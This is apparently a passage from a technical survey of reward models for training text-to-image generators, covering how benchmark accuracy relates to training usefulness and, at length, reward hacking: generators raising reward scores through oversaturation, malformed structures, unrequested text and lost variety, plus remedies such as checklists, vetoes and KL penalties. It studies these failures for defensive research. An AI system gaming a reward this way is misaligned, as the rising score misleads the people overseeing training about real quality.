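Accuracy on stored pairs depends only on which image scores higher. A reward model that scores three images 1, 2 and 3 has the same accuracy as one that scores them 1, 2 and 30, but the two could train a generator very differently. ReFL also depends on how the score changes with each pixel, which stored pairs don't test.

Stored pairs also often come from different generators, whereas GRPO compares images from a single generator. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 79.7% on text-to-image pairs from different generators and 70.4% on pairs from the same generator. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%.

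Hu and colleagues report that accuracy on their benchmark predicts usefulness, with correlations above 0.8, based on a test in which seven VLMs chose the best of eight outputs. That test covers only outputs the generator already produces, but training changes the generator, so it can produce kinds of images the reward model has never scored.

Two reward models with similar accuracy can be useful for different things. Su and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on about 120,000 ordinary preference pairs and about 37,000 pairs that each had one image and two captions. It reached 66.3% accuracy on ImageReward's test set, slightly below HPSv3's 66.8%. But when it chose the best of 50 images from FLUX.1-schnell, 78.1% of the chosen images passed GenEval's object checks, compared with 75.7% for the next-best reward model. Training generators on its rewards with DiffusionNFT also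 raised GenEval accuracy more than using the other reward models did.

A more accurate reward model can still be associated with a better-trained image model. *HPSv3++* describes two Qwen-Image models that differed only in the reward model used to train them. Twelve people compared the two models' images on 100 prompts and preferred those from the model trained with HPSv3++ 77.5% of the time.

### RewardDance: do larger reward models help?

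Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, tested the effect of size directly. They built reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters from InternVL, a family of open VLMs, and used them with ReFL on FLUX.1-dev and on ByteDance's own Seedream 3.0. The main version judges each new image against a reference:

1. Before this training stage, the generator makes up to 16 images for a prompt. The reward model compares them in pairs and selects the best as references.
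2. During training, the generator makes a new image for the same prompt.
3. The reward model receives both images, the prompt and a list of criteria, with a question about whether the new image is better. The reward is the probability of "yes".
4. ReFL sends the gradient of that probability back into the generator.

The reward models also learned to explain their answers by training on examples written by a larger VLM. For ReFL, Wu and colleagues used the format that puts "yes" or "no" before the explanation, so they could read the reward from the first word.

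People then checked whether the generators' images showed the main elements of 240 prompts. The table gives this alignment score, out of 100, and the reward models' accuracy on two sets of stored pairs. The "familiar" pairs came from the same collection as the training data, and the "unfamiliar" pairs from public datasets.

| Reward model | Accuracy, familiar pairs | Accuracy, unfamiliar pairs | FLUX.1-dev alignment | Seedream 3.0 alignment |
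|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger reward models generally produced better alignment, especially for Seedream. The 4-billion-parameter model was less accurate than the 2-billion one on familiar pairs, yet it trained Seedream much better. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unfamiliar pairs better predicts a reward model's usefulness, but their table gives this little support. Across the five sizes, the correlation between accuracy and Seedream's alignment is 0.89 for unfamiliar pairs and 0.82 for familiar ones. For FLUX, it is higher for familiar pairs (0.88) than for unfamiliar ones (0.75).

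The reward model's size mattered more than whether it used the probability of "yes" as the score. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Seedream scored 80.7 using an ordinary scoring head, 81.0 using the probability of "yes", and 81.6 using that probability with a reference image. Adding the explanations to the reward model's training raised the score to 83.6. The quality of the references also mattered. Seedream scored 83.6 with the two best of 16 images as references and 80.6 with the two worst. A poor reference may make "yes" almost certain, leaving only a small gradient.

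### Did RewardDance resolve reward hacking?

Wu and colleagues claim that it did, and their main evidence is the variance of the reward during training. With the smaller reward models, the rewards soon settled into a narrow range, which they interpret as the generator collapsing into uniform, high-scoring images. With the 26-billion-parameter model, the rewards stayed widely spread, which they interpret as continued exploration.

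But the variance of the reward depends on the reward model as well as the images. Suppose one reward model gives four images scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and another gives the same images 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Both rank the images in the same order, but the first set of scores has 100 times the variance. So a small reward model whose scores cluster near 1 would show low variance even if the images were still diverse.

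The spread of a reward model's scores can grow even as the images become less diverse. In experiments with HPSv3++, a generator's images grew more alike during reinforcement learning, yet the standard deviation of HPSv3++'s scores within groups of images rose from 1.23 to 2.67, while HPSv3's fell from 1.07 to 0.82. HPSv3++ is unusual because its training is designed to spread the scores apart. Even on a fixed set of Qwen-Image pictures, changing only the number that represents training progress raised the standard deviation from 0.99 to 1.21.

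The human scores show that larger reward models improved the images' alignment with the prompt, but the judges checked only alignment, and Wu and colleagues did not measure the diversity of the images directly. A generator could score well while its images became repetitive, oversaturated or unrealistic, so the claim that RewardDance resolved reward hacking goes well beyond this evidence.

### Scoring images before they are finished

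All of these reward models judge finished images. *DRM* instead builds its reward model from a diffusion model, which already works with noisy latents. Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed the last three layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's denoising network and added a scoring head. They trained it with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, mixing the same amount of noise into both images of each preference pair. This method, like SPO, assumes that noise doesn't change which image people would prefer.

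On HPDv3, the model chose correctly on 74.0% of clean pairs. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 73.0%, halfway along the noise scale, then to 65.1% three quarters of the way along. This accuracy depended heavily on the diffusion model's pretraining on image generation. After one round of training on small images, the pretrained version reached 71.9%, compared with 59.3% for one that started from random weights.

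Because DRM can score any noisy latent, Zhang and colleagues could give GRPO a separate reward at every step. At each step, they sampled six possible next latents and compared their scores. Ordinary GRPO with the same reward model took about 3.5 times as much computing time.

DRM is another case in which accuracy on stored pairs poorly predicted training results. Its accuracy on HPDv3 is about 3 points below HPSv3's, yet Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached an HPSv3 score of 10.07 after ordinary GRPO training with DRM, compared with 9.71 after training with HPSv3. The step-by-step version reached 10.28. No people judged the images, so these results don't show which look better.

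*DiT-Reward* (2026), which also starts from a diffusion model, reached 77.6% on HPDv3. When used with Flow-GRPO, it biased the generator differently than a VLM reward model trained on the same preferences did. The paper suggests that diffusion models are more sensitive to visual structure, while VLMs are better at judging whether an image follows the text.

A reward model for latents could also be useful for ReFL. The gradient would no longer have to pass through the image decoder, and the generator could receive feedback at noisy steps where the clean-image estimate is still blurry. Zhang and colleagues used DRM only with GRPO and to choose among latents during generation, so they didn't test whether its gradients are good enough for ReFL.

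## Why can the reward score rise while the images get worse?

Reward hacking is a rise in the score without a matching rise in what people value. It had already appeared in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization experiments, and it affects image generators too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects it with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Under strong optimization, superficial features can dominate the score.

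Two faults in a reward model can make the score rise while the images get worse. The model may give high scores for the wrong features, such as bright colors over correct anatomy, which affects every training method. Its score may also have steep slopes unrelated to quality, like the ripple in the one-number example, and reward backpropagation follows those slopes directly.

### What are the signs?

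The high-frequency noise in Zhang and colleagues' ReFL images is one sign that images are getting worse as the reward score rises. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) shows others, including horizontal and vertical stripes in images from DanceGRPO. In a model trained to write text, the words gradually spread over the picture until little of the requested scene remained.

Colors often drift too. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, using HPSv2 as the reward model. The score kept rising, but around step 160 the images became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward as the reward model, they became unnaturally dark instead.

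Some changes look attractive but don't match the prompt. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 training steps with HPSv3, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and the image still scored highly.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao et al., 2026) compared the effects of several rewards on Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image generator. Training with HPS led to vivid, oversaturated scenes. Training with an object detector as the reward led to plain scenes centered on the requested objects, which are easy to detect. With every reward, the model also generated malformed structures, such as duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

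A loss of variety is harder to spot because each image may look fine on its own. If someone requests four pictures and gets four near-copies, a score for single images doesn't measure the repetition. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies this loss of variety as a form of reward hacking.

### Steep slopes

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that still change a classifier's answer. They propose that a reward model is least trustworthy where small changes to the image alter its score sharply. To measure this sharpness, they compare the score of each generated image x with the lowest score within a short distance ρ:

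$$S = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} r(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Taking one step against the reward's gradient gives an approximation of the lowest score. For small ρ, the sharpness is therefore about ρ times the gradient's length. For example, a gradient of length 20 and a ρ of 0.01 would give a sharpness of about 0.2.

Kim and Sim tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT-K, using HPSv2 as the reward, and tracked sharpness throughout training. They used two held-out scores, PickScore and ImageReward, as stand-ins for human judges. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so sharper slopes went with worse images by both measures.

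This supports the theory, but it doesn't show that sharpness caused the decline, because many properties of the images change together during training. The held-out judges are also reward models, and PickScore has the same basic design as HPSv2, so the two may share some faults.

Their remedy, RSA-FT, replaces the reward of an image with the lowest reward nearby. Suppose one image scores 0.90 but drops to 0.30 after a tiny change, while another scores 0.80 and never drops below 0.78. The ordinary reward favors the first image, but the flattened reward favors the second. One update goes as follows:

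1. Generate an image, and compute the reward's gradient with respect to both the image and the generator's weights.
2. Shift the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the reward, and generate the image again.
3. Shift the new image slightly in the direction that lowered the original image's reward.
4. Compute the gradient at this shifted point, and use it to update the original weights.

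The reward model needs no retraining, but generating the image and computing the gradient twice roughly doubles the work per update.

RSA-FT raised ReFL's HPS v2.1 score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.350 to 0.358 and its PickScore from 21.96 to 22.13. It raised AlignProp's HPS v2.1 score much more, from 0.249 to 0.320, but AlignProp without RSA-FT had barely improved on the untuned model's 0.236, so it had unusual room for improvement. Kim and Sim also ran a human study, but they treat it only as supporting evidence because it had 17 participants.

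The FID between the fine-tuned model's images and the original model's, which measures how far apart they are, fell from 76 to 49 for ReFL but rose from 89 to 93 for DRTune.

Flattening can remove narrow peaks in the reward but not broad errors. If a reward model gives high scores to oversaturated images in general, images similar to an oversaturated one will score well too, so flattening won't correct the error.

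### When the reward measures the wrong thing

Hong and colleagues tested whether reward models penalize malformed structures. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with a clean image and a flawed one for the same prompt. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than guessing. ImageReward did so in 68%, and an aesthetics predictor in only 42%. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Training on such rewards therefore does little to correct errors like the wrong number of fingers.

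RewardDance's results with larger reward models suggest that a better preference model might help. Ban, Hsu and colleagues tested this in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), with far more human data than earlier projects had. Most of the team works at Arena, a company whose website lets people compare images from two anonymous models and vote for one. They used about five million votes on images from more than 100 generators to train a reward model based on the VLM Qwen3.6-27B.

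They then used DiffusionNFT to tune FLUX.2-dev, a flow-matching generator with 32 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts from Arena's users. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the tuned and original models' images on 1,000 other prompts, judging each pair in both orders. The researchers evaluated five checkpoints from each run and reported the best.

With the preference reward alone, the best checkpoint won only 50.7% of comparisons, essentially a tie. The reward kept rising while overall quality leveled off and then fell. The images remained attractive but increasingly omitted things specified in the prompts. This can happen because, in a single score, a gain in one quality can outweigh a loss in another. If a more dramatic background adds 0.5 points and a missing object subtracts 0.2, an image with both changes scores 0.3 higher.

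DiffusionNFT uses only the values of the reward, so reward hacking doesn't require reward gradients.

### Adding checklists

Ban and colleagues next added two rewards based on yes-or-no questions. Gemini models wrote the questions in advance, and Qwen3.6-27B answered them during training.

- The faithfulness reward checks that requested things are present, with an average of 18 questions per prompt. Some questions depend on others. If an image contains no keys, for example, it automatically fails a question about where the keys are.
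- The constraint reward checks that the image contains nothing unwanted. It applies only to strict prompts, such as a request for a logo with no background, because other prompts leave room for invention.

The rewards were normalized separately and added with equal weights. The table shows how often the tuned models beat the original FLUX.2-dev, measured with either Arena's preference model or PickScore.

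| Training rewards | With Arena's model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Preference, faithfulness, and constraints on all prompts | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| Preference, faithfulness, and constraints on strict prompts | 64.2% | 58.1% |

Faithfulness alone had a win rate of only 36.6%, so the checklists complemented the preference reward but couldn't replace it. When Ban and colleagues applied constraints to every prompt, the generator removed harmless background details, in one example leaving a flat white field.

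Gemini models both wrote the checklists and judged the results, which may have favored the models trained with checklists. A second judge, GPT-5.4, also rated the model trained with both checklists and preferences higher, at 56.1% against 41.7% for the preference-only model. But the benefit was smaller on 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2, where Gemini gave the two models 56.3% and 52.7%. Ban and colleagues suggest that these prompts are simpler and so depend less on following instructions closely.

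The same approach worked on Ideogram 4, another open generator, but the preference reward did more damage there. When tuned on preference and text-accuracy rewards, the model won 26.6% of comparisons with the original. Adding both checklists raised its win rate to 55.3%.

### Blocking known exploits

Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the model trained with checklists and found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, and it drifted toward photographs even when the prompt named a style of illustration. They wrote a detector for each exploit. The text detector examines only the generated image, while the style detector compares that image with the original model's image for the same prompt.

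A detected exploit triggers a veto. With z for the normalized preference reward and v equal to 1 when a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0)$$

The veto lowers a preference reward of 1.2 to 0 if a detector finds garbled text in the image, but leaves a reward of −0.5 unchanged. Images without garbled text get no bonus. When the researchers replaced the veto with a bonus for passing the detectors, the generator had another reward to exploit, and it won only 52.6% of comparisons, compared with 63.5% with the veto.

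Adding the veto did not raise the win rate above the 64.2% reached with the checklists alone, although the model trained with it won more often because of clean text. Averaging the weights of the two models gave the final improvement, to 66.0%. Averaging two checkpoints from the veto run reached only 64.4%, which suggests that the generator had learned somewhat different things from the two sets of rewards.

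People then compared the models without knowing which was which. The original FLUX.2-dev had an Elo rating of 1,133, the checklist model 1,190 and the final model 1,202. The final model's 69-point gain over the original corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Each rating is uncertain by about 13 points, so the improvement over the original is clear, but the 12-point difference between the tuned models isn't. People did not vote on the preference-only model, so the evidence that it failed comes from AI judges.

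More votes did make the preference model more useful in combination with the checklists. The generator's win rate was 53.7% when the preference model learned from 10,000 pairs, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. The difference between 100,000 and 500,000 is too small to interpret, because Ban and colleagues used a single random seed and their confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. Still, the total gain of 10.5 points is large and suggests that better preference data and explicit checks are both worthwhile.

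### Staying close to the original model

A KL penalty limits how far the generator can move toward exploiting the reward. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, it slowed training but preserved image quality, and Liu and colleagues found that stopping the unpenalized run early did not have the same effect.

Other experiments support the penalty. In *dFlowGRPO* (2026), which adapts GRPO to generators that work with discrete tokens, a model trained on GenEval scored higher on most other rewards when training included the penalty. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 model on several rewards, and a moderate penalty reduced early hacking of PickScore and HPSv2 without lowering any final reward.

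The KL penalty protects variety less well. Suppose the original model produces photographs and paintings equally often for a prompt, and training eliminates the paintings. The KL divergence is only log 2 ≈ 0.69, because it averages over the images that the trained model still produces. With β = 0.1, the penalty for losing every painting is about 0.07 points of reward. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) adds that the original model provides weak guidance once training reaches images it rarely produced, and that deviations accumulate over the denoising steps.

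Reversing the divergence, so that it averages over real images, penalizes the generator for losing variety. If the real images include paintings and the generator can no longer produce any, the penalty becomes infinite. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes DDRL, a method that uses this reversed divergence. Its developers tested it with more than a million GPU-hours of training and 10,000 human evaluations. DDRL needs a suitable collection of real images, and the generator will tend to keep that collection's faults as well as its variety. The survey also describes GARDO, which penalizes images whose reward is uncertain and gives more reward for diversity.

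Early stopping takes less compute, but it limits the improvement as well as the damage. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* that it halts training before a collapse without removing the cause. Arena's experiment supports them. It used a form of early stopping, choosing the best of five checkpoints, yet the preference-only model just tied with the original. When PickScore was the only reward, every checkpoint lost to the original.

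### Using several rewards

An exploit that raises one reward may lower another. When Ba and colleagues trained a generator on the CLIP score alone, that score rose by 7.3% after 400 steps while HPS fell by 2.8%. Training on both scores would discourage some of the changes that raised CLIP but lowered HPS.

Combining two rewards may not prevent this, because they can share a fault, and people still have to decide how much weight each gets. Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector and still got oversaturated, malformed images. Wang, Li and colleagues combined HPSv2 with the CLIP score, which raised FLUX.1-dev's score on UniGenBench, their benchmark of prompt agreement, from 58.8 with HPSv2 alone to 61.8. The untuned model had scored 61.3, so most of that gain only reversed the drop caused by HPSv2.

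Ba and colleagues also criticize the use of one target score for every prompt. For example, if the best natural image for a prompt scores 1.5, ReFL's cap of 2 means the loss keeps pushing the score up by another half point, which may be possible only through an exploit. Their method instead generates several images for each prompt in advance and trains toward the combinations of scores that no other image matches or beats on every reward. A VLM checks for early signs of collapse, removes the reward model responsible and returns training to an earlier checkpoint.

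With this method, 48% of images beat the baseline on both of two rewards, but only 17% did so on all four. If each reward were an independent coin toss, the figures would be 25% and 6%. The average score can therefore rise on every reward even when few individual images improve on all of them. People still preferred the method's images nearly 80% of the time, so an image doesn't have to improve on every reward to be better overall.

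### Comparing images within a group

Wang, Li and colleagues blame part of the problem on GRPO's normalization, which amplifies trivial differences between nearly equal scores. Their method, Pref-GRPO, has a VLM compare every pair of images in the group and uses the share of comparisons each image wins as its reward.

Win rates don't remove this amplification. If the VLM ranks four nearly identical images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which produce the same advantages that four clearly different images would get. Win rates do limit the effect of an extreme score. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above the rest can have an advantage of up to 2.65, but an image that wins every comparison in a consistent ranking gets only 1.53. This limit may matter more for stability than the larger spread that Wang, Li and colleagues emphasize.

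A separate experiment tested the change in objective by converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates. The table shows the results for FLUX.1-dev on UniGenBench, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

| Reward | UniGenBench score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 |
| UnifiedReward, scores | 63.6 |
| UnifiedReward, scores converted to win rates | 64.3 |
| Pref-GRPO, direct comparisons | 69.5 |
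| Pref-GRPO, 10% of comparisons flipped | 67.9 |

The conversion visibly reduced the drift toward dark images, so the objective seems to affect reward hacking. But it raised the benchmark score by only 0.7 points. Another 5.1 points came from switching to a VLM that compares images directly and is probably a better judge.

Reversing a random 10% of the verdicts during Pref-GRPO training lowered the score by only 1.5 points. The small drop is unsurprising because random reversals preserve the order of the images on average. An image with a true win rate of w would have an average win rate of 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w. A judge that consistently prefers dark images would be more harmful because its errors would all favor darker images. The test shows that Pref-GRPO tolerates random noise, but it doesn't show whether the method tolerates this kind of bias.

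Comparing every pair also takes longer. For groups of eight, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3, and for groups of 16 it took 22 seconds instead of 5. Win rates also don't reward variety, so if one style wins every comparison, training still concentrates on it.

### Learning the criteria from examples

Arena's checklists depend on the prompt, whereas AutoRubric-T2I learns one set of general criteria from 256 preference pairs:

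1. A VLM explains why people preferred one image in each pair and turns its explanations into general criteria.
2. A VLM scores both images on each criterion, using its probability of answering "yes".
3. A regression gives each criterion a weight and discards those that add little to predictions of the human choices.
4. The VLM examines pairs that the remaining criteria rank incorrectly, proposes new criteria, and the process repeats.

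The reward is the weighted sum of the scores. Unlike with a single preference score, researchers can read the criteria and see which ones an image failed. But the VLM has to answer several questions about every training image, and the reward may still not penalize an exploit that none of the criteria cover.

Kao and colleagues used this reward with Flow-GRPO to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On short prompts from UniGenBench++, the model's score rose from 61.0 to 62.7, while training with HPSv3 lowered it to 58.8. On long prompts, the score rose from 64.0 to 66.9 with the learned criteria and fell to 62.6 with HPSv3.

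Thirty people also chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They picked the image from AutoRubric-T2I 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The published confidence interval, 40.7% to 48.9%, matches a calculation that treats all 600 choices as independent. Because the choices cover only 20 prompts, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Hong and colleagues used a narrower reward, ArtifactReward, in which a VLM judges whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. They refined the VLM's instructions on about 200 example images, and it chose the clean image in 80% of their test pairs. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS when training Janus-Pro raised realism on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Evidently, some of the visual appeal that HPS had encouraged was incompatible with realism.
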